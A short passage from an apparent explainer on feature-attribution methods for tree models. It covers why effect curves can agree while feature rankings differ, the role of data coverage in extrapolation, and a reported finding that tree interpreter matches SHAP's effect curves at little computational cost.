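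Curves can agree while rankings differ because a tiny change in either curve may swap two features of nearly equal importance. The condition about coverage fits the results on extrapolation, since methods that evaluate the model at different unlikely combinations of feature values can differ most where data are scarce. Flora and colleagues also found that tree interpreter, a lesser-known attribution method for tree models, gave effect curves comparable to SHAP's with little computation.
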